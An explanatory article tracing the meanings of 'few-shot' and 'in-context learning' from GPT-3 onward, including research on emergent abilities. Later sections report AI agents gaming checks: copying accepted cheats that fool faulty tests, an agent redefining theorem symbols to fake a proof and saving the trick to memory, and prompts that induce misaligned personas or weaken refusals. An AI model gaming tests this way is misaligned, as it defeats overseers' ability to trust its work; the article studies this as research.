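# "Few-shot" and "in-context learning" in AI safety: history and meanings

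## Where the terms came from and what GPT-3's authors meant

"Few-shot" and "in-context learning" describe a language model doing a task better because of something in its input, without further training. A model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, will probably supply the French. The terms became common after May 2020, when researchers at OpenAI presented the model GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) borrowed "few-shot" from an older branch of machine learning and used it alongside "in-context learning". People have since used both terms for a way of writing prompts, for an ability that is stronger in larger models, and for a learning process that may occur inside the network. Each meaning raises a different concern in AI safety, so it matters which one a writer intends.

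### How a language model works

A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones (GPT-3's average about 0.7 words), and computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment with a smaller, more specific collection, such as a few thousand questions with correct answers.

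After training, the weights normally don't change. When someone types a prompt, the network processes the text once, in a step called a forward pass, and outputs probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at one time, including its own output. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 English words.

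### The older meanings

Few-shot learning was a research topic well before GPT-3, mostly in image recognition. A typical test gives a system a handful of labelled pictures from classes it has never seen and asks it to sort new pictures into those classes. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (2023) puts the usual number of examples at 1 to 10, with new classes in every round. A system that learns from scratch does badly at this, so researchers used meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which they trained systems on many such small tasks, hoping they would learn new ones quickly.

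One well-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), dates from 2017. *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (2023) describes MAML as having two loops. The inner loop adapts the network to one task from a few examples, and the outer loop looks for starting weights that make this adaptation fast. Both loops change the weights. In a parallel line of work, which *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) traces back to 2016, the inner loop changes only the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input. The GPT-3 paper describes something close to this, except that nobody had prepared a set of small tasks for GPT-3 to practise on.

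GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2 (2019), did tasks "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning or examples. The researchers phrased each task so that the answer would be the natural continuation of the text. To get a summary, they put "tl;dr" after an article and took whatever GPT-2 wrote next. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, thought this "weird and goofy" as a practical method but a fine demonstration of how much a text predictor picks up. GPT-2 scored poorly, getting 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and by 2020 it was more than 35 points behind the best system on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation.

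### The definitions in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues set out a range of conditions that differ in how much data about the specific task the model gets. At one end is fine-tuning, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and new weights at the end of it. They did not fine-tune GPT-3. The conditions they did test leave the weights alone:

- **Zero-shot:** the prompt holds an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
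- **One-shot:** the prompt holds an instruction and a single worked example, which is often how people explain a task to each other.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt holds as many worked examples as will fit in the window, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unfinished case for the model to complete.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" explains in-context learning using the two loops of meta-learning. Pretraining is the outer loop, in which the model develops a broad set of skills and pattern-recognition abilities. In-context learning is the paper's name for the inner loop, which takes place "within the forward-pass" on each stretch of text. The paper's diagram hints at why predicting text might produce in-context learning. A single document can repeat the same small task many times, such as in a list of sums or corrected misspellings, and a model that recognizes the task after the first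 few lines will predict the remaining ones better.

By this definition, zero-shot prompting also uses in-context learning, since the instruction is part of the context. Many later writers overlook this and treat "few-shot" and "in-context" as synonyms.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" already contains all three of the later senses. "Few-shot" names a way to run a test. The paper also describes in-context learning "abilities", which it measures in eight models of increasing size. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew. The inner loop is a claim about what the network does while it reads, or at least a picture of it. The paper moves between these senses with little comment, which is natural in a paper that introduces a vocabulary.

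A footnote in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" explains that earlier work had sometimes used "zero-shot transfer" for the whole approach, which was confusing when the prompt contained examples. It adds that the new terms are meant to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. The paper's discussion of limitations treats this as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the examples in the prompt look just like material in the training data, and at the other, the model learns a skill "entirely de novo". In between, the model recognizes a familiar task in a different format or style. The paper says that translation must be learned in pretraining, and that unscrambling words is among the tasks more likely to be learned from the prompt.

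Trivia is a good example of a task that GPT-3 mostly recognizes rather than learns from the prompt. On TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The sample questions could hardly have taught it the answers to other questions, so at most they showed what sort of answer was wanted.

### Removing symbols and reversing words

To find cases nearer the other end, Brown and colleagues made up five tasks in which the model has to recover a word from a distorted version of it. They used 10,000 common words of 5 to 14 letters for each task and put 100 solved examples in the few-shot prompts. The full-size GPT-3 scored as follows:

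| Task | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letter | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
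| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In the first row, GPT-3 recovered about one word in twelve with only an instruction and two in three with 100 examples, though only the prompt had changed. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that a model which already had the skill should have shown it when told what to do, and that tasks this artificial were unlikely to appear in the training text. The paper concludes that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", but admits uncertainty about what the training text contained.

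That is a sensible reading of the numbers, though I don't-know answers would fit them too.

A low zero-shot score can mean that the model lacked the skill, or only that the instruction failed to bring it out. The paper calls the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even people may need an example to see what format is wanted. A single example raised GPT-3's score from 8.3% to 45.4%, and a jump that large seems to come at least partly from clarifying the task. The paper's search for test items in the training data doesn't help much here, because it ignored punctuation, which is what this task is about, and so produced many false matches.

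None of the eight models could do the reversal task in the last row, even though the rule is very simple and 100 examples make it clear. Tokens may be part of the trouble, since the model receives chunks of words and has to work out the letters inside them, but the other four tasks need letters as well. Giving GPT-3 examples worked for some rules and failed completely for reversal, which is evidence against the view that it could learn whatever rule the examples showed.

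### The argument of 2020

The alignment community, which works on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, took up the new vocabulary within days. Rohin Shah titled issue 102 of his *Alignment Newsletter*, dated 3 June 2020, "Meta learning by GPT-3, and a list of full proposals for AI alignment". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) newsletter included a summary by the essayist Gwern Branwen, who was struck by GPT-3's "crazy runtime meta-learning". Many alignment readers therefore first encountered the strongest version of the claim, that the model had learned how to learn.

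*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) argued that GPT-3's meta-learning had emerged without anyone building it in. In Branwen's account, pretraining text contains so many slightly different problems that a large enough network does better by learning a general routine that adapts to each problem than by memorizing answers or learning a separate routine for each. Branwen suggested that GPT-3's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, acts as "fast weights", temporary settings that the network derives from the text it is given. GPT-2 had perhaps been too small for this, or had trained too briefly. Branwen also quoted the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whose group had seen meta-learning appear in very different systems. Botvinick thought that meta-learning was inevitable in a system with memory trained by reinforcement on a series of related tasks.

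The important word for safety in Branwen's account is "unpredicted", because if learning to learn arrives as a by-product of size, other abilities might too. Branwen took the episode as proof that AI researchers had no working model of their own field's progress, which overstates the case a little. Brown and colleagues had written that in-context learning might well improve strongly with scale, and had trained GPT-3 to find out, so onlookers were more surprised than OpenAI was.

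nostalgebraist had read the same paper in the same week and found it disappointing. The complaint was partly about arithmetic, where the authors gave GPT-3 50 solved problems before each new one. Suppose GPT-3 had worked out ordinary addition from its training text. Then it hardly needs examples, because the plus sign means what it always means. Or suppose it has a general power to reason in any formal system, including made-up ones where the plus sign means something else. Then the examples do matter, since they tell it which system is in use, but a power like that would be astonishing in a text predictor and the authors ought to have put it in the headline. nostalgebraist guessed that they had a third thing in mind: training teaches the model how to add, and the prompt tells it that adding is what is wanted now. On this view the examples "locate the task".

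nostalgebraist asked what the model could learn from a 50th example of addition that it had not learned from the first 49, since the last one could only rule out some contrived rule that agrees with addition nearly all the time. nostalgebraist also complained that the paper had few graphs of performance against the number of examples, and that on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the line was nearly flat after the first example. Brown and colleagues describe the same SuperGLUE scores as steadily improving.

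The question about example 50 is a good objection to the claim that GPT-3 learns arithmetic from its examples, though less of an objection to GPT-3 itself. It has less force against the symbol task, where going from one example to 100 raised the score by more than 20 points. Even there, the higher score doesn't settle whether GPT-3 was learning the task, because a model that only identifies a familiar task may also do so more reliably with each example. Distinguishing the two explanations took other experiments, such as putting random answers in the examples. One result did look like real learning to nostalgebraist, who wondered why the paper made so little of it. After reading a definition of the invented noun "farduddle", GPT-3 could use it in a sentence. The paper tested only six such cases.

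In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, saying that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion and that newer evidence further weakened the case for the label. But nostalgebraist retracted the claim that the paper was about the least interesting one imaginable on its subject, and admitted having been too confident that big models are basically small ones scaled up. The most telling retraction was of the assumption that nobody would seriously use few-shot prompts to get work done. OpenAI had "blindsided" nostalgebraist by offering GPT-3 as a service that worked in just that way. By the summer of 2021, some of the first excitement had worn off in the newsletters too. Shah's issue 152 led with a paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues under the title "How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities".

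### Where the words went next

The number in "few-shot" soon stopped meaning much. As context windows grew, researchers began filling them with hundreds of examples and calling this "many-shot" in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues say this has begun to erode the "few-shot" part of the name, but they keep the old term because it is widely used. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses "many-shot learning" for ordinary training on large datasets, which is nearly the opposite. Programmers now also say that a model "one-shotted" an app when the code worked on the first attempt, even if the prompt contained no examples, which would make it zero-shot in the terms of 2020.

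Safety researchers now also apply "in-context" to other things. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not want. In-context reward hacking develops while the model is in use, from feedback in its context window, without any training. In "out-of-context reasoning", by contrast, the model draws on something it learned in training that does not appear in the prompt, even as a hint, so reading the prompt will not reveal where the behaviour came from.

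Lampinen and colleagues want to widen in-context learning itself. They count any case in which earlier material in a sequence helps the model predict later material, provided that the model acquired this habit by training over many sequences. Their test compares two ideal predictors. One sees the whole sequence so far, o₁ to oₜ, and the other sees only the current item oₜ and its position t. With L for the loss, the measure of prediction error, in-context learning has something to work on whenever

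E[L(π*(o₁, …, oₜ))] < E[L(π*(oₜ, t))]

that is, whenever the best predictor with the history makes smaller errors on average than the best one without it. (The paper prints the two sides the other way round, but its explanation makes the intention clear.) Following an instruction passes this test, and so does playing a role. So does working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". Few-shot prompting becomes one narrow case, in which the helpful material happens to be a list of parallel pairs.

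The wide definition matches how some researchers were already measuring in-context learning, by how much better a model predicts the later tokens of a document than the early ones. But under this definition nearly every language model, including small ones, has the ability to some degree, so a claim that in-context learning "appears" at a certain size makes sense only under a narrower definition. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes pretraining as a form of in-context learning whose context is the entire training set. Used this broadly, the term no longer makes the distinction it was meant to make, between learning in the prompt and learning in the weights.

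Alignment writers have instead tied in-context learning to a specific mechanism. Training adjusts weights by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each reduce the error. The LessWrong post *Gradient descent in activation space* discusses a theory that GPT models do something similar to their activations, layer by layer, as they read a prompt. Its author was disappointed by two papers on the idea but saw its appeal, since the theory would make GPT an accidental mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, possibly towards its own objective.

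| Sense | What the words refer to | A sentence that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A way of prompting | Worked examples in the prompt, with the weights unchanged | "We ran the test few-shot, with 32 examples in each prompt." |
| An ability | How much a model gains from what is in its context window | "The larger model is better at in-context learning: the same ten examples help it more." |
| A process inside the model | A learning-like computation during the forward pass | "The model learns in context by something like gradient descent on its activations." |

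## Few-shot prompting: what examples do, and how they change behaviour without retraining

A few-shot prompt for sorting film reviews might look like this:

```
Review: The plot made no sense.
Label: negative

Review: I laughed the whole way through.
Label: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Label:
```

The model continues the text, most likely with "negative". *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes this as conditioning on pairs of inputs and outputs together with a new input. If the K pairs are (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K) and the new question is x, the model computes

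P_θ(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x)

which is the probability of an answer y given everything above it. The θ stands for the weights. When an answer runs to several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in view. K is 2 in the prompt above and 0 in a zero-shot prompt. Fine-tuning on the same two reviews would change θ and so affect every later prompt, whereas here they influence only the text that follows them.

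The formula doesn't show whether the model learns how to judge reviews from the examples or only learns that judging reviews is the task. In 2020, nostalgebraist argued for the second view, and over the next three years several groups tested it by removing or corrupting the examples.

### Missing, random and reversed labels

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tried to get the benefit of examples without using any. They tested two of the smaller GPT-3 models on translating French into English, a task where examples had helped GPT-3 a lot. They measured the results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. With the prompt format from the GPT-3 paper, the larger of the two models scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. With a plainer format that marked the sentences "French:" and "English:", it scored 33.3 with no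 examples. Adding one example to the plainer prompt lowered the score to 27.6, and ten examples only brought it back to 33.4. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that the model sometimes treated the single example as part of the same story as the new sentence, and included some of its content in the translation.

Better wording could therefore replace ten examples, at least for a skill the model already had. But it could not fully replace examples, since Brown and colleagues had reported scores above 36 for models of similar size given 64 examples. Translation is also a poor test of whether models learn new skills from examples, because no one thinks a model learns French from ten sentences.

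Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, kept the example inputs but replaced their labels with random ones. In the film prompt, this would mean labelling each review "positive" or "negative" at random. They put 16 examples in each prompt and tested models up to the size of the full GPT-3 on 26 datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences, or the labels with random English words, often lowered scores more. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out.

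The result surprised many people, and it's easy to read too much into it. With two possible labels, choosing at random leaves about half of them correct, so the labels are noisy but don't follow an opposite rule. The averages also hide a good deal of variation. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that correct labels mattered much more for some models and datasets than for others.

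Two later papers support the view that examples mostly locate a task. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) measured how much memorized training data different prompts surfaced, and found that examples without their labels surfaced the most. Where examples improved performance, the improvement correlated strongly with the amount of memorized material, though both could rise for some other reason, such as how common a dataset is on the internet. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, in which a system counts as learning a task if, given enough examples, it will very probably make few errors on new cases. They proved that if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up any of those tasks from a modest number of examples, mostly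 by identifying which one it is facing. The proof doesn't cover tasks outside that mixture.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) made the label test harsher in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by reversing the labels. In the film prompt, "The plot made no sense" would be positive and "I laughed the whole way through" negative, so a model that follows the examples should call the last review positive. The researchers scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the reversed examples scores very low. On seven datasets, small models kept answering by the ordinary meaning of the words, while large ones followed the examples. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from about 90% to about 22%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, attributes the small models' behaviour to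 their reliance on associations from pretraining.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that labels hardly matter, though task location could still explain it. A model could identify the familiar task of judging reviews and then swap the two words, which takes very little learning. That explanation works less well for another test, in which models had to find the dividing line between two groups of number lists, using labels that had no inherent connection to the numbers. Sufficiently large models managed this too. Wei and colleagues also found that PaLM, a Google model, became less likely to follow reversed labels after training on instructions. How much examples can change a model's behaviour therefore depends on its later training as well as its size.

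### A larger test of whether it is learning

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, revised in February 2026, took on both the definition and the evidence. One reason to deny that it is learning is that the model doesn't store anything from the examples, and only deduces an answer from them and from what it already knew. de Wynter agrees that deduction isn't always learning, but argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition. Definitions like the one in the PAC framework look at results, and ask whether errors on new cases become rare with enough examples. They don't require the information to end up in the weights.

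Experiments are needed to tell whether in-context learning is good learning. De Wynter ran a large ablation study, removing or varying one factor at a time to see its effect. The factors included memorization, pretraining, the style and wording of the prompt, and differences between the examples and the test cases. The tasks were formal problems, such as matching patterns in strings, finding a path through a maze or adding up the coins put into a vending machine.

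According to TechTalks (2025), accuracy kept rising with more examples and often peaked at 50 to 100, far more than "few-shot" suggests. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered less as examples were added. Even "word salad" prompts, which replaced the instructions with nonsense, eventually did nearly as well as clear ones. This fits poorly with the simplest version of task location, in which one or two examples should identify the task and the rest should add nothing.

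The models relied on regularities in the examples and did much worse when the test cases had a different structure. Chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples include written-out reasoning, were often the most accurate but also the most sensitive to this change. A summary by the DAIR.AI Academy, *Is In Context Learning Learning*, reports that models solved about 94% of the pattern-matching cases but still had difficulty with reversal, which GPT-3 had failed at in 2020. It also reports that peak accuracy differed by up to 31% between closely related tasks, and that simple methods such as decision trees beat the language models' average on about half the tasks.

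The gaps in performance between related tasks are the best evidence here against a general learning ability, since a system that could learn any simple rule from examples should handle two similar rules about equally well. The comparison with decision trees is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an average over many prompts presumably includes nonsense prompts that nobody would choose in practice.

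### What developers advise

Examples are less useful for hard problems with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting consistently made the model perform worse, and told users to describe the problem directly. In its guide to its reasoning models, OpenAI advised people to try a prompt without examples first, add a few if the output had complicated requirements, and make sure they agreed closely with the instructions. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that strong models no longer did better at mathematics with worked examples than with a simple request to reason step by step. The examples mainly affected the format of the answer.

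Other advice from the same period was more favourable to examples. Anthropic recommended three to five varied examples as a reliable way to control format, tone and structure, and Google's guide to Gemini recommended always including some. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a developer may find format and tone easier to show than to describe, however capable the model is. This use of examples is also roughly what Min and colleagues would have predicted.

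### Bad behaviour from examples

If a prompt can set a model's tone, it can probably change other behaviour too. Developers train a model to behave safely, test it and release it with its weights fixed, but users then supply text that the testers never saw. In the formula, θ stays the same after release while the examples to the right of the bar change, so the answers may change too. This is the safety concern with few-shot prompting itself, and it doesn't require the model to learn anything new, because a prompt only has to locate bad behaviour the model can already produce.

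Researchers first saw emergent misalignment in fine-tuning, when models trained on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, began giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They tried to produce the same effect with examples in a prompt and failed. A 2025 preprint, *Emergent Misalignment Via In-context Learning*, reports that examples in a prompt can produce it. Each prompt contained examples from one of three narrow datasets, such as harmful medical advice, followed by a question about another subject. With 64 examples, the three frontier models tested gave broadly misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time. With 256, the rate reached 58% in the worst case.

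When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, about two thirds of the misaligned answers came with reasoning that adopted a reckless or dangerous persona. This looks like task location again, except that the models infer a character from the examples instead of a task, since 256 pieces of terrible advice are good evidence of what sort of author is writing. Few ordinary users would write such a prompt, and 58% is the top of the range. The 2% rate at the bottom is perhaps more worrying in practice, because it is easy to miss in a short test.

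The effect doesn't appear with every dataset. A forum post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, describes a related effect, in which harmless facts about a historical figure lead a model to adopt that figure's persona on unrelated subjects. Examples in a prompt could produce this without fine-tuning, but not with three of the original research's datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Long runs of examples can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

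### Agents that copy a cheat

These prompts were artificial, but an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, collects examples as it works. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when some of those examples are bad. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems in which one test was faulty and only code written to fool it could pass. The instructions forbade such code. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

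Agents that ran on the model gpt-5.6-luna and worked alone broke the rule 7% of the time. Agents in teams could also open a file that listed their teammates' code and marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Among those that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in view, which gives something close to a few-shot curve for bad behaviour:

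| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the rise comes with the first example. The 44% in the top row is far above the 7% for agents working alone, and Vaid traced that kind of gap to one sentence that only the teams had received, telling them that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Before seeing anyone else cheat, 30 of 68 single agents given this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

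Vaid presents the spread of cheating as social influence, comparable to people breaking a rule after watching others get away with it, and not as in-context learning. The evidence is that copying fell from 96% to 68% when a label said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68% is still a lot of copying, and Vaid also suggests, citing Brown and colleagues, that models "readily adopt solutions demonstrated in context". Honest code could never pass the faulty test, and the teammate's cheat showed how to pass it. This second explanation is effectively in-context learning, and both explanations are probably partly right.

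Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may explain this, though another group had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, used a more everyday setting, a small software project that in some versions already contained an approved cheat. In 200 runs, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code never copied it. Mawer concludes that agents learn to cheat more from the rules for accepting work than from old code. But all the runs used Claude models, so the choice of model could explain the result just as well.

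### Good behaviour from examples

The same technique can make a model behave better. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, worked with base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but not yet trained to act as assistants. A base model may answer a question with more questions. The researchers' method, URIAL, puts a short description of a helpful assistant and as few as three fixed examples of good answers before every question. On their own test of 1,000 instructions, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat versions that their developers had fine-tuned as assistants.

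Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that alignment training is fairly superficial and mostly selects a style of answer that the base model could already produce. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the claim on other benchmarks and found that URIAL usually fell short of fine-tuning, and that adding more examples didn't reliably close the gap. Politeness is also easier to test than safety under pressure. If a model behaves well because of three examples at the start of a prompt, 200 examples of bad behaviour later in the prompt might override them.

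In Vaid's teams, warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning.

### Long contexts and stored memory

The change arguably ends with the context, since deleting the conversation restores the old model, which isn't true after fine-tuning. Vaid's results partly support this. Some agents saw an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty team record. They cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread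 during the first problem, but every agent followed the rule on the second.

The reply is weaker for systems that save what they write. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One of them redefined the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true, and the automatic checker accepted the proof. The agent saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform also added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. No weights changed, but text from one run could now enter the context of later runs. Something similar could happen slowly in ordinary software. In the 80 runs where the code Mawer's agents were editing contained the old cheat, they never removed it, so it would still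 be there for the next agent to read.

A safety test that always starts from an empty context will miss this. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations, and the same reasoning applies to long conversations and to memory files built up over weeks. Testers can't try every possible context, and a context that causes trouble may not look dangerous. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted piece of code was enough. But testers can read the text in a context, which makes a problem there easier to look for than one in the weights. An operator can search a memory file for cheats and delete them, though this has to happen before the next agent reads the file.

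## In-context learning as an ability that appears with scale

Larger models are usually better at using examples in a prompt. Safety researchers often use the word "emergent" for two separate claims. The first is that in-context learning arose although nobody trained for it, which would mean that developers may not know everything their model can do. The second is that particular abilities, usually measured with few-shot prompts, are missing in small models and appear suddenly at some size. In that case, tests on a small model may not show what a larger one can do. Either claim could be true without the other, since a skill can improve gradually without anyone training for it, or appear suddenly even though developers did train for it.

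There is good evidence for the first claim, both in language models and in models of other kinds of data. Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, tested models of text, DNA, proteins, images, time series and integer sequences. They made up 100 rules for changing a string of eight bits, such as reversing it or swapping its halves, and wrote the bits as digits, DNA letters, pixels and so on. They then compared prompts that paired each input with its correct output against prompts that shuffled the outputs. Correct pairing would not help a model that only picked up what the outputs look like. With the longest prompts, it raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points in the protein model and 31.4 in the integer model. A small chess model gained nothing, and a music model gained about one point. Larger models in a family tended to gain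 more, but the DNA model with 7 billion weights did better than the one with 40 billion.

### Smooth averages and sudden arithmetic

The second claim also goes back to GPT-3, where the evidence was mixed. Brown and colleagues averaged their models' scores over 42 benchmarks and found that zero-shot performance rose steadily with size, while few-shot performance rose faster. Arithmetic improved much more abruptly. Given worked examples, the model with 13 billion weights got two-digit addition right about half the time, and the one with 175 billion got it right every time. On three-digit addition, the score rose from under 10% to about 80%. The larger model had probably not memorized the sums, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

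Brown and colleagues had no model between those two sizes, so their graph can't show whether the ability arrived in one step or built up gradually over the thirteenfold increase. Either way, it contrasted sharply with the smooth average, and Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that this contrast is typical of large models. A company can forecast how much better a bigger model will be at predicting text, which makes the investment less risky, but it can't forecast as well which tasks the model will be able to do.

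In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that large models have and smaller ones lack. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of cases from five families of models, including unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and taking a test of 57 school and university subjects. They also counted techniques that only help large models. Asking for written-out reasoning began to beat ordinary prompts in models with roughly 100 billion weights. They left open whether further growth would bring more such abilities, but thought the best candidates were tasks that no model could yet do.

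Their table puts the emergence of three-digit addition at 13 billion weights. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the scores as 1% at 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Whether the ability "appeared" at 13 billion therefore depends on whether 8% counts as having it.

### How the scoring can make a jump

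In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows, following (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, so that probability is

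p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which also rises smoothly. But an exact-match score gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If the answer has m tokens and errors are independent, the score is roughly p(N)^m. With five tokens, the arithmetic works out like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
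| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

For a five-token answer, raising the accuracy on each token from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the exact-match score from 3% to 59%, while the number of wrong tokens falls linearly. The same reasoning makes GPT-3's jump look milder. If a sum has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Accuracy per digit roughly doubled when the model doubled in size, and again when it grew thirteenfold. This is only a rough guide because errors in real sums aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit.

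They tested the idea on GPT-3 models of several sizes. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps in multiplication and addition became smooth curves. When they kept the exact-match score but used many more test problems, the small models scored slightly above chance, where earlier tests had recorded no ability. They also looked at the emergent abilities reported by others on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the model rates the right option most likely and none otherwise. They also produced jumps in image models by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

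An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presented the result as a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they write that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities.

### What survives a smoother score

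People who use a model mostly care whether the whole answer is right. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, so it does well on a count of wrong tokens, but its answer is 7,000 too low. A program with one wrong token may not run at all. Safety depends on what a model can be used for, and that can change abruptly even when the underlying improvement is smooth.

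Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six of their tasks, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the score was still flat, but they couldn't predict from this when the score would rise. Wu and Lo ran into the same problem in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024). On a word-unscrambling task, partial-credit scores tracked exact match so poorly that even a perfect forecast of the partial-credit score would not usefully predict how many answers would be correct.

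Some jumps also remain when accuracy is replaced with a continuous score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked models of three sizes through training and measured the probability they gave to the right answer on two multiple-choice exams. This probability stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value and then rose, just as accuracy did. Du and colleagues plotted performance against loss, while Wei and colleagues plotted it against model size. The later graphs therefore show that an ability can start to improve sharply during training, which isn't quite the same as showing that it appears at some number of weights.

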